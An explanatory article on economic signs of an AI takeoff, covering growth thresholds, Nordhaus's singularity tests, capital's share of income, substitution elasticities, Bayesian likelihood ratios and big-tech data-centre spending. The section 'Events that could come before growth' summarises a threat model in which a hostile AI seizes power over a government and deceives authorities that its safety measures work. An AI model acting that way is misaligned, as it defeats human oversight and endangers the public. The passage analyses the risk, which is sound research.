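# Economic signs of an AI takeoff: investment, energy, the price of cognitive work, wages and interest rates

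## What a sign of takeoff has to tell apart

An AI takeoff is a rapid acceleration of technical progress and economic output caused by artificial intelligence, with growth far above the historical 2 to 3% a year. No economy has gone through one. If one began, it should change quantities that statistical offices, companies and financial markets already record: spending on chips and power, the price of work done at a computer, wages, the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and interest rates. Economists and AI researchers have proposed all of these as signs. Most of them also change for ordinary reasons, and several would change in much the same way during an investment boom that ended in losses.

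Walt Rostow used "takeoff" in 1960 to describe countries whose growth accelerates out of stagnation, as the economist Mark Spiegel and a co-author recount. The AI sense extends the idea to economies that are already rich, and some mainstream economists now take it seriously. *We Must Act Now* (2026), a Stanford Digital Economy Lab statement whose signatories include sixteen Nobel laureates, warns that AI could bring a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution.

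### Research, technology and physical output

People use the word for accelerations of quite different scope. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, separates them.

In the narrowest loop, AI systems do the work of AI researchers and find better algorithms, which produce better AI systems that continue the research. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance. If one generation of systems doubles the performance of the next, but that generation improves its successor by only a factor of 1.5, the burst of progress fades. The paper gives roughly even odds that the loop would accelerate. The loop could run for some time in a handful of companies and have almost no visible effect on the national accounts.

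A "technology explosion" is the same thing across science and engineering, and the paper's benchmark for it is a century of progress in a decade. Total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in that time, close to a doubling every year, whereas human research effort grows by about 4% a year. So much growth is needed because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. The need for laboratory equipment and drug trials would hold some fields back even if cognitive work became abundant.

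In an "industrial explosion", robots and factories build more robots and factories with hardly any human workers. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that physical output in a fully automated economy would double roughly every year. The estimate is based on the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other.

A sign of one of these need not be a sign of the others. Soaring pay for AI researchers relates to the feedback loop within AI research, while electricity generation relates more to factories and data centres. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* similarly distinguishes a takeoff of AI's capabilities from a takeoff of its impact on the world. He measures the capabilities takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could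 automate all of them. His model's median estimate, in the 2023 summary that Open Philanthropy published, is about three years. Regulation or a shortage of equipment could still delay the impact for decades. If AI research sped up a hundredfold but world growth stayed at 3%, that would be at most a precursor to an economic takeoff.

### How fast is fast enough

An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, sets the threshold for a "singularity" at 20% a year, which doubles the economy in a little under four years (*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, 2017). Much of the literature uses 30%, which doubles it in a little over two and a half years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines growth as explosive in a year when world output, after inflation, exceeds 130% of its highest value in any earlier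 year. Without the comparison to the earlier peak, a quick recovery from a war or a pandemic could count as explosive growth.

Davidson also marks the start of the process, at 5% world growth. The five-year average of world growth last exceeded that rate in 1974. The number of years growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% then measures the speed of the takeoff.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different test in 2018. He calls a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expects the same pattern at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The label misleads people, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown. The test is therefore useful for judging how much warning the growth figures would give,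 but it is little help in judging whether a takeoff happens.

Davidson restates the test using ratios of successive doubling times. If output took 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2, and he treats a ratio of 4 or more as fast. In his historical table, the five doublings since 1913 all have ratios below 2, and the four before them, going back to 1100, have ratios between 2 and 3. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for cases that would have failed Christiano's test and found them only in prehistory. World output doubled between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, and had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. A doubling between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the start of agriculture, probably fails too, though the records are sparse. A fast takeoff would therefore be unprecedented in several thousand years, which is some reason to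 doubt it, but Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave it about one chance in three.

Steady progress in AI can still fail the test for slow takeoff if the AI sector grows fast enough. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that a sector that starts tiny and grows very quickly hardly affects total output until it is about to dominate it. A commenter on the post gave an example in which AI output adds to human output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which raises the total from twice human output to four times. Over the four years before that, AI's growth from almost nothing to parity, together with ordinary human growth, had already more than doubled the total, so the takeoff counts as slow.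 If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans do. The whole economy has then grown by only about a quarter over the preceding four years, so the takeoff counts as fast.

All these yardsticks rely on measured output, and some people expect them to be irrelevant. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that the decisive events could come years before growth changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in his 2021 exchange with Christiano, expected output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ended.

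### Why labour limits growth

Economists explain output by capital, labour and technology. Capital is the stock of machines, buildings and computers, and labour is the work people do. Technology covers whatever lets the same machines and the same hours produce more. Statisticians estimate it as total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra capital and extra labour leave unexplained. One standard formula, with the values that Erdil and Besiroglu use, is

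Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where Y is output, A technology, L labour and K capital. Suppose the workforce stays the same and capital grows tenfold. Output only doubles, because 10 to the power 0.3 is about 2. There are too few people to run the new machines. Meanwhile ten times as many machines wear out each year, so replacements eat up a growing part of what the economy produces, and in the end investment does no more than keep the existing stock in repair.

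If labour had grown tenfold as well, output would have grown tenfold. But firms cannot manufacture workers, and the workforce grows roughly as fast as the population. This is why, over the long run, output per person has risen only about as fast as technology has improved.

Machines able to do people's jobs would change this, because firms could then buy more labour out of their earnings, just as they buy lathes. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how fast such an economy would grow even if technology stood still. Growth exceeds 30% a year when

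c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of an AI system that does one worker's job and s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They put c at about $15,000, from the price of computing hardware and an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. A saving rate of about 20% is then enough, and Western countries have saved at that rate in the past. The $15,000 assumes software that uses computation as efficiently as the brain does, and a much higher true cost would undo the result.

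But technology would probably improve too, since some of the new digital workers would do research. Output would fund research, research would raise output, and the growth rate could climb. Ideas get harder to find, though. By one estimate for the US economy, each 1% of growth in research inputs eventually brings only about 0.32% of growth in technology. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth still accelerates if a 1% increase in capital (which now includes the digital workers) raises output by more than about 0.68%. If doubling every input doubles output, a 1% increase in capital raises output by 1%, which is above that threshold.

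The weak point in this argument is the assumption that machines replace nearly all labour. AI that could only think would still need physical labour, materials and buildings. In Davidson's model, if cognitive labour becomes unlimited but machinery and technology stay the same, output rises about fourfold and then stops growing. Erdil and Besiroglu add that regulation, land and energy could also limit growth. They give widespread automation followed by explosive growth about a 50% chance by the end of the century, but warn against putting much confidence in that number.

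### Three hypotheses

Under ordinary growth, AI is one more useful technology. Firms adopt it, some jobs change a lot, and the economy keeps growing near its historical rate.

An investment boom is a surge of spending on a technology, whether or not that spending earns back its cost. The booms that matter here are those that disappoint investors, such as British railways in the 1840s and American fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. The tracks and cables stayed useful, but many of the people who paid for them lost money.

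The remaining hypothesis is takeoff.

To assign probabilities to the three possibilities, we have to make them mutually exclusive by judging them over the same period, such as the next fifteen years. Otherwise two of them could both come true, since a boom could collapse within that period and the same technology could transform the economy a generation later.

A takeoff is fairly easy to tell apart from ordinary growth, because under ordinary growth not much would happen. It is harder to tell apart from a boom, because executives who expect enormous returns from AI order chips, sign contracts for electricity and bid up the pay of specialists whether or not they are right. Building a data centre also counts as output while the work goes on, so a boom can lift measured growth for a few years. The difference shows only in whether the finished equipment earns enough to cover its cost.

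### What an observation is worth

The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the old odds between the two hypotheses by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

In an invented example, someone starts with a 10% probability of takeoff, 30% of a boom that disappoints and 60% of ordinary growth, and then sees investment in AI surge. A surge is nearly certain under takeoff or a boom, and unlikely under ordinary growth. The new probability of each outcome is its starting probability multiplied by the chance of a surge under that outcome, divided by the sum of all three products, which is 0.44.

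| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of a surge | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | 10% | 0.95 | 0.095 | 22% |
| Boom that disappoints | 30% | 0.95 | 0.285 | 65% |
| Ordinary growth | 60% | 0.10 | 0.060 | 14% |

Takeoff has become more than twice as likely, entirely because ordinary growth has become less likely. The likelihood ratio of takeoff to ordinary growth is 9.5, but the ratio of takeoff to the boom is exactly 1, so the boom is still three times as likely as takeoff. An observer who started with the same odds between takeoff and ordinary growth, but never considered a boom, would now put takeoff at 61%. A lot of excited commentary on AI spending contains this mistake of leaving out the boom.

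The surge is still worth watching for because, with these numbers, flat investment would have cut the probability of takeoff to below 1%. But to raise the probability of takeoff relative to that of a boom, the observer needs evidence that is more likely under takeoff. An observation three times as likely under takeoff as under a boom would make the two equally probable.

### Leading signs, direct signs, and how they fail

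Leading signs, such as investment and share prices, move before output growth does because they reflect expectations or preparations. Direct signs, such as productivity and capital's share of income, reflect results. But leading signs largely record opinion, which in a boom is mistaken. For this reason, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of twelve indicators updated monthly, mostly favors direct measures and calls leading ones more speculative. In July 2026 it reported no decisive evidence of a transformation. Some of its indicators are both leading and direct, such as real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation), which respond both to what lenders expect and to what capital earns now.

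Either kind of sign can fail to identify a takeoff because something else could cause it. Faster productivity growth is the central prediction of every takeoff model, yet Nordhaus says it provides no "strong differential diagnosis", since it could have other sources. Each plausible alternative cause makes the observation more likely under the rival hypotheses, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1.

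Late arrival is mainly a weakness of direct signs. Davidson warns that economic measures may respond only long after AI has acquired dangerous capabilities. If productivity, for example, would look normal in the early years of a takeoff, normal productivity today is weak evidence against one.

Some signs that would be excellent in theory are hard to measure. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is how easily machines replace workers when their relative prices change, is central to the question. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab leaves it out because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. For now, it also leaves out productivity gains that the standard accounts miss, because regular data on them are scarce almost by definition.

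Sometimes the theory does not determine whether a quantity should rise or fall. Nordhaus expected the ratio of capital to output to rise on the way to a singularity. The Lab agrees that some kinds of capital may pile up early, before automation raises output much, but it expects each unit of capital to produce more and more later, which would lower the ratio. Someone who believes in a takeoff could then claim either a rise or a fall as support. The ratio can count as evidence only if that person says beforehand which stage the economy is in.

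## Output, productivity and capital's share of income

Growth figures would eventually show whether a takeoff had happened, but in July 2026 they showed no sign of one. US output was growing at about its historical average, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and neither output per hour nor total factor productivity had departed from its recent path.

Statisticians calculate growth in total factor productivity (TFP) by subtracting two amounts from output growth. The first is the growth of capital multiplied by capital's share of income, and the second is the growth of hours worked multiplied by labour's share. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours by 1%, and owners of capital receive 40% of income and workers 60%. Capital then accounts for 1.6 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.6, which leaves 0.8 for TFP.

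Total factor productivity (TFP) is more useful than output per hour for judging an investment boom because it subtracts the contribution of added equipment. When companies build many data centres, output per hour can rise just because each worker has more equipment. If the data centres turn out to earn little, TFP growth falls. But a takeoff might not raise TFP growth for long. In the economy that Erdil and Besiroglu describe, where machines can replace workers, output can grow by 30% a year with no improvement in technology. Once nearly all income went to capital, the TFP calculation would subtract nearly all of that growth as the contribution of added machines. TFP growth could then be close to zero, so it makes sense to read it only alongside output.

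In the data Nordhaus used, US total factor productivity grew by an average of 1.3% a year between 1949 and 2014, with a slight downward trend. Growth picked up after 1990, but the improvement faded after the mid-2000s. Early acceleration is hard to recognise because such a pickup can be temporary. Econlib (2005), discussing the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast of ever faster technological progress, asked how anyone would know that the economy was heading for much higher growth until it was almost there. If productivity growth started at 1.6% a year and doubled every decade, it would reach only 2.3% after five years, a rise no larger than ordinary swings between decades. After thirty years it would be nearly 13%.

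### From faster tasks to higher output

AI can make people much faster at a task without making the economy grow much faster. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

A software release also takes design, testing, review and decisions about what to build. If these take as long as before, they limit how many more releases faster coding can produce. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the number of releases rises by 30%. Even instantaneous coding would raise it by only 56%. The effect on GDP would be smaller still. If software were 3% of the economy, 30% more of it would add about 0.9% to output, as a one-time gain. Growth keeps rising only if AI goes on to speed up the remaining work, both in software and in the rest of the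 economy.

Companies also need time to reorganise around a new technology, and GDP leaves out some of its products. The national accounts value goods at their prices, so a free service adds nothing. If a translation that used to cost $100 becomes free, measured spending falls by $100 although nobody is worse off. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that the statistics did not capture an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley.

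Nordhaus doubts that the missing part is large. When a business uses free software, the benefit appears in its measured output. For example, an airline that schedules its planes better carries more passengers with the same fleet. Businesses bought 77% of US information technology goods and services in 2002. Consumers' purchases came to about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus assumes, as an upper limit, that the statistics understate productivity growth in these products by 10% a year. He calculates that aggregate productivity growth would then be understated by 0.025% a year, but 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%, ten times as much.

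To value the time people spend online, he also assumes that an average adult uses the internet for 1.5 hours a day, a third of it for personal purposes, and gains $9 an hour over the next best use of that personal time. For 245 million adults this comes to about $400 billion a year, though he reports $135 billion. If the benefit built up from nothing over twenty years, measured growth was too low by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year.

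With both corrections, the missing growth is large enough to affect comparisons between decades, since TFP grows by only about 1% a year, but far too small to hide a takeoff. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* finds that even the largest estimate of unmeasured benefits covers less than a third of the output lost to the slowdown that began in the mid-2000s. But these calculations concern the internet before chatbots, and the gap between measured and actual growth could widen if AI made many services that people now pay for nearly free.

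### Events that could come before growth

Kokotajlo's objection to GDP would hold even if the statistics were perfect. His concern is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different AI capabilities and arrive after different delays. He thinks there is a good chance the point of no return would come first, possibly by years.

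Part of the argument is that AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people to speed up the whole economy, whereas a single very capable system might be enough to gain power over a government, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Building factories and displacing established companies also takes years, while a coup or a war can be quicker. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo adds that an AI system with hostile aims might only need to persuade the authorities that its safety measures worked. Rival states might also keep their best systems out of the market, so that growth stayed normal while the technology advanced.

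Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European expansion. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. World output was still on the path it had followed since antiquity, and its growth picked up strongly only around 1850. The precedent shows that power can shift without a change in growth, but it helps little with timing, because nobody expects a gap close to a century and a half with AI. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on it.

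One reply is that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can take power, so some rise in growth should come first. Kokotajlo answers that growth might not accelerate noticeably until AI had automated something like 30% of human tasks, and that this 30% could well include enough to make a takeover possible. The disagreement is therefore over which tasks AI masters first, which growth statistics do not measure. He claims only that nobody should count on growth for a warning, not that the point of no return must come before growth accelerates.

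For example, if normal growth had a probability of 90% shortly before a takeoff and 98% without one, the likelihood ratio would be 0.92, so observing normal growth would hardly change the odds of a takeoff. Kokotajlo prefers to track the market value of leading AI companies, which is an earlier sign than growth but depends on investors' opinions.

### Substitution and capital's share

Nordhaus published his tests for a singularity as a working paper in 2015 and revised them for a journal article in 2021. Both versions start from the observation that cheap computing does not by itself make an economy grow. Consumers "cannot eat the electronic output" of their phones, he writes, and most production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information. Whether cheap computing leads to a singularity depends on how far information can replace these other inputs.

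In his model, firms produce output from information capital (computers, software and the like) and one other input, which he calls labour and which also includes all other kinds of capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace one with the other. When it is above 1, the inputs are gross substitutes. In a competitive economy, the incomes of the two inputs are then related by

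capital's share ÷ labour's share = b × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

where K is the amount of capital, counting improvements in its quality, L is the amount of labour and b is a constant. Two forces act on the shares when capital becomes more plentiful. There is more of it to earn an income, but each unit earns less compared with the wage. The elasticity determines which force is stronger.

Suppose capital receives 40% of income and labour 60%, and the ratio of capital to labour (K/L) grows tenfold. If the elasticity of substitution σ is 1.25, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is 0.2, and the ratio of capital's share to labour's rises by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.58, from 0.67 to 1.06. Capital's share therefore rises to 51%. If σ is 0.8, the exponent is −0.25, the ratio falls to 0.37 and capital's share drops to 27%. If σ is 1, capital's share stays at 40% however much capital there is.

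The share matters because it determines how much an increase in capital contributes to growth. If capital's share is 40%, then 10% more capital raises output by about 4%. If the share falls towards zero, extra capital hardly helps, and in Nordhaus's model growth in output per worker comes to a stop even though computers keep improving. If it rises towards 100%, output becomes proportional to capital and the limit that labour set on growth disappears. Output then grows at the rate

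g = h + s × (Y/K) − d

where h is the annual improvement in the quality of capital, s is the part of output that the economy invests, Y/K is output per unit of capital before counting quality improvements, and d is the rate at which capital wears out. Better machines produce more output per unit, so Y/K grows at the rate h. If h is 10%, the middle term doubles about every seven years. The growth rate itself keeps rising, without limit, although the pace of technical progress never changes.

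Nordhaus simulated this with σ at 1.25, capital improving by 10% a year and a constant amount of labour. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. By year 80, capital takes almost all of the income, but wages are growing by 200% a year because total income is growing faster than labour's share is shrinking. Pay can therefore rise while labour's share falls, at least in a model that treats all workers as alike.

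How soon capital's share of income rises depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Under the formula, if σ is 1.25, the ratio of capital to labor (K/L) must rise nearly 8,000-fold to take capital's share from 40% to 80%. If σ is 2, the ratio must rise 36-fold, and if σ is 5, less than tenfold.

What people buy can have a similar effect. If information becomes 10% a year cheaper relative to handicrafts and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25, spending on information rises by about 2.5% a year relative to handicrafts. Information gradually dominates the budget, and total consumption eventually grows as fast as the information sector. If the elasticity is 0.8, spending on handicrafts rises by about 2% a year relative to information, and slow progress in handicrafts limits the growth of total consumption. Economists call this second case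 Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it.

### What Nordhaus found

The working paper reports seven tests on US data ending between 2012 and 2014. Five were negative and two were positive. Nordhaus's 2021 article has six tests, only four of them from the working paper.

| Sign of an approaching takeoff | 2015 working paper | 2021 article |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Negative | Not among the six |
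| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Positive |
| Prices of capital goods fall ever faster | Negative | Not among the six |
| Capital rises quickly relative to output | Negative | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Positive | Positive |
| Wage growth rises | Negative | Not among the six |
| Elasticity of substitution is above 1 | Not tested directly | Ambiguous |
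| Official accounts miss a growing amount of productivity growth | Discussed, not scored | Negative |

Nordhaus examined consumer spending on 89 categories of goods and services going back to 1929. Over the whole period, the categories that became relatively cheap tended to lose their share of spending. Within information technology, computers gained share as they became much cheaper, but photographic equipment lost share despite also becoming cheaper. In the industries with the best data, the net effect was to slow consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, and by much less if gasoline is excluded.

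The price of capital goods relative to wages fell by 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012, more slowly than before. Real wages grew by 2% a year in the 1990s and 1.1% a year afterwards.

The information capital test was barely positive. Computers and other information-processing equipment fell from 4.5% of private capital in 1990 to 3.7% in 2012, but information capital's total share rose because software grew from 0.7% to 1.6% and research and development from 2.8% to 3.6%. Counting all research as information capital is generous, since it includes work such as developing drugs. At that pace, information capital would not dominate the capital stock within a century. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that information-processing equipment's share of business equipment has since returned to its level of the early 2000s. Buying chips raises this share whether or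 not the chips ever pay for themselves, so the recovery is about as likely in a boom as in a takeoff.

Capital's share of income is more informative because it depends on what capital earns. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share passes 80%. When he wrote, the share was near 40% and had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that rate it would take about 85 years to reach 80%, so he estimates that it will do so around 2100, give or take 20 years depending on the period used to estimate the trend.

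### How much weight the tests can bear

The economist Robin Hanson broadly accepted Nordhaus's result. In his post *Failed Singularity Model*, he notes that Nordhaus's model is only one possible model of a singularity, but praises it as a standard for later work and asks whether anyone can find a simple model that fits the data better. He also raises a difficulty that the working paper had left out. The best estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour were below 1, and the model cannot produce a takeoff at such values.

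The evidence on this has not become much clearer. In a later review, Nordhaus put the elasticity for the whole economy close to 1 and could not reliably distinguish it from 1. Devesh Raval's estimates for individual manufacturing plants are lower, between 0.3 and 0.5 in the long run. The whole economy can substitute capital for labour more easily than individual plants can, because when wages rise customers also switch to products that need less labour. But all these estimates are based on past machines. A loom can't replace the manager of the mill, and an AI system that could would change the elasticity itself. The estimates are therefore good evidence that labour remained a bottleneck under earlier technologies, but much weaker evidence that it will remain one under AI.

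The extrapolation to 2100 is the least convincing step. A takeoff would be a break in the trend, so its date can't be predicted by assuming the trend continues. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* describes an earlier break. For most of the past 7,000 years world output doubled about every 900 years, and then within a few centuries the doubling time fell to about 15 years. Anyone extending the trend from 1700 would have missed the Industrial Revolution. Even in Nordhaus's model, a straight line gives too late a date because capital accumulates faster as growth rises. He calls the projection "clearly a primitive exercise" and presents his conclusion as tentative, suggesting that others repeat the tests as new data arrive.

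The tests are more useful for judging the present. If a takeoff had been close in 2014, several of these quantities should already have been changing quickly, but they weren't.

### Other reasons for capital's share to rise

Capital's share has kept rising since then. Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported in July 2026 that the long upward trend was continuing with no sign of slowing, and counts this as strong evidence for a transformation. But the trend is older than modern AI, and the formula gives a reason to doubt that better machines caused it. With an elasticity (σ) of 1.25 and a capital share near 40%, a rise of 0.47 points a year requires effective capital to grow almost 10% a year faster than labour. In official figures, which already adjust for quality, private capital grew slightly more slowly than output from 2000 to 2012, and output grew by only a few per cent a year. Either the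 adjustments miss most of the improvement in capital, or the elasticity is far higher than economists think, or something else raised the share. If the elasticity is below 1, a rising share would suggest that effective capital was becoming scarcer relative to labour, whereas in a takeoff it becomes more abundant.

Several things other than new machines could have raised capital's share of income, including housing. The national accounts include the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes, and treat most of it as income from capital, so capital's share can rise when housing becomes more expensive. Housing can't be the whole explanation, because the share also rose in non-farm business, which excludes owner-occupied homes.

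Market power would have the same effect. Nordhaus counts all income other than workers' pay as capital income, so if a company with few competitors raises its prices, the extra profit goes into capital's share even though the company's equipment is no more productive. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* notes that profits had been unusually high since before the slowdown began. We can't tell from high profits alone whether companies have better machines or face less competition.

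Some of the rise may come from how statisticians sort incomes. A self-employed plumber's earnings are partly pay for work and partly a return on tools and a van, and statisticians can only guess at the split. Capital income in these figures also includes depreciation, the money firms need to replace worn-out equipment. Suppose a company spends $100 million on chips that last four years and earns $25 million a year from them after paying its staff. It makes no profit over the four years, but the $25 million still counts as capital income each year. If AI shifted investment from buildings to short-lived chips, capital's share could therefore rise with no improvement in returns. Capital's share after depreciation avoids this problem and would better distinguish a takeoff from a disappointing boom.

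### Why the capital-output ratio can move either way

Nordhaus's equations allow both the early rise in the capital-output ratio that he expected and the later fall that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects. His predicted rise is in capital measured in efficiency units, which count a machine that does twice the work as two machines. While labour is still important, this effective capital grows faster than output. Once capital's share of income approaches 100%, output becomes proportional to effective capital, and the ratio levels off. If we count capital without its quality improvements, the ratio eventually falls at the rate h, or roughly 10% a year in the simulation.

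In the official data, private capital fell relative to output by 0.5% a year from 1960 to 1990, by 1.2% a year in the 1990s and by 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012. Nordhaus scored this as a negative result. The decline fits neither an early takeoff, in which the ratio would rise, nor a late one, in which it would fall amid enormous growth. An investment boom makes the ratio harder to interpret, because data centres add to the capital stock as soon as they are built but to output only when customers pay to use them. A rise over the next few years could therefore reflect either a delay in demand for the new equipment or a lasting lack of it.

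### Following a dollar through the supply chain

Capital's average share of income across the whole economy can hide a group of industries that now need almost no workers. A single industry's capital share can overstate automation, because a factory with no employees may still rely on miners, truck drivers and engineers at other firms for everything it buys.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab deals with this by calculating a network-adjusted private capital share, which is the part of each dollar spent on a product that eventually goes to owners of capital, counting payments through the whole chain of suppliers. An industry's network-adjusted share is what its own capital receives from each dollar of sales, plus its spending on each input multiplied by that input's network-adjusted share. Suppose a factory with no workers keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales as capital income and spends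 60 cents on parts. If half of the spending on parts eventually goes to capital, the factory's network-adjusted share is 40 + 30 = 70 cents per dollar, or 70%, and the remaining 30 cents go to workers in the supply chain.

A capital share of 100% would mean that no one in the chain was paid for work. If such a chain also produced the machines it used, it could double in size without hiring anybody, as in the industrial explosion of the previous section. It could start in only part of the economy, so the Lab tracks the highest share in any industry, as well as the share in electronics, which makes computing equipment. In July 2026 the share in electronics was flat or slightly falling. The highest share in any industry was flat and below a peak from earlier in the century.

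This is better evidence against a takeoff in progress than normal GDP growth, because a self-sufficient chain would raise capital's share of its income while the chain was still too small to affect the national total. The measure is less useful for proving that a takeoff has begun, because an oil field can have a high capital share when its oil is valuable, and a chip designer can have one when it has few competitors. A rise would be more convincing if the number of workers behind each unit of output was also falling throughout the chain.

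### When land stopped limiting growth

Land in pre-industrial England is a historical example of a limiting input that lost its importance. It supplied food, firewood and fodder for draught animals. When the population grew, more people had to live off the same fields, and wages fell. Until about 1600, wages rose only when the population declined. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) have reconstructed how this changed.

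Productivity began to grow slowly after 1600. From 1750 to 1800 the population increased by about 45%, which in medieval conditions would have reduced wages by more than a quarter. Wages stagnated instead, and after 1800 they grew more in sixty years than in the previous two hundred. The capital stock was also growing quickly. Land rents stayed almost flat, although more people and more capital competing for the same fields should have raised them sharply.

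A likely explanation is coal. Steam engines could do the work of horses, which needed pasture, and coal replaced firewood, which needed forests. Land was still useful, and landowners were not ruined, but the economy could now grow without using much more land.

If AI affected labour as coal affected land, labour's share of income would shrink. Wages wouldn't have to fall, just as rents didn't. Total pay might stay flat, or even rise, while output rose much faster.

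But labour has far more varied uses than farmland had, and AI could replace workers in many industries while the economy still depended on them in others. If demand for what those other industries produce grew quickly, as demand for health care does when people get richer, labour's share of income could stay high for a long time. Labour's share may also give little early warning. Land rents did not rise during the same decades in which growth accelerated, so they would have helped an observer at the time understand the acceleration but not predict it.

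## Investment in chips and data centres

Investment should respond to an approaching takeoff much sooner than labour's share of income does, because someone has to buy the chips before AI systems can do paid work on them. A chip's value depends on what it will earn over its life. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, supposes that a chip costing $2 an hour to run can do the work of an office employee. The chip could then bring in $20 or even $200 an hour, and companies would put trillions of dollars into making more.

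The profit on each chip falls as the number of chips grows. If everyone had a hundred expert systems checking every small decision, another chip would earn less than it cost, unless robots let AI do physical work as well. Long before that point, buyers would face a shortage. Factories for chips and memory take years to build, so a sudden rise in demand mostly raises prices at first. If spending on chips grows by 80% in a year but the factories can deliver only 20% more, the price of a chip must rise by 50%, since 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8. Spending then grows much faster than the amount of work the chips can do.

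### What the companies are spending

Four American companies do most of the buying. Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in 2025, according to the Financial Times. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend up to $725 billion that year, according to The Wealth Advisor's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) records how the plans changed.

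| Planned capex for 2026, $ billion | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

In the third quarter the four spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Bank of America estimates up to $1,163 billion for the largest cloud companies, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

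In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), the finance professor Jessica Wachter and her co-author Jonathan Wachter add Oracle to the four companies and find that capex rose from 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 to 1.2% in 2025. The companies' forecasts imply 2.4% for 2026. The comparison is loose because the companies also build abroad.

Capex is an imperfect measure of spending on AI, as the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) explain in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. It includes spending unrelated to AI. Only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, for example, went to its cloud division. Capex can also miss leased data centres, which make up a growing share of the data centres companies use. Meta's obligations under future data-centre leases reached $279 billion in July, up from $183 billion three months earlier,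 according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*.

Spending on imported equipment adds to investment but not to GDP. If an American company buys a $10 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $10 million, and GDP stays the same. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in US output over the year to the end of 2025. Soto and colleagues, who subtract imports, find that the contribution varied a lot from quarter to quarter.

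### How much spending a takeoff would justify

The research group Epoch AI has built a growth model in which investment leads to automation and automation pays for more investment. The model, *GATE* (2025), has three parts. In the first, money buys computing power. The stock of it changes each year by

I × H − d × Q

where I is spending on chips and data centres, H is the computing power that a dollar buys, Q is the existing stock and d is the rate at which the stock wears out. Research raises H and also makes software more efficient, though discoveries get harder over time.

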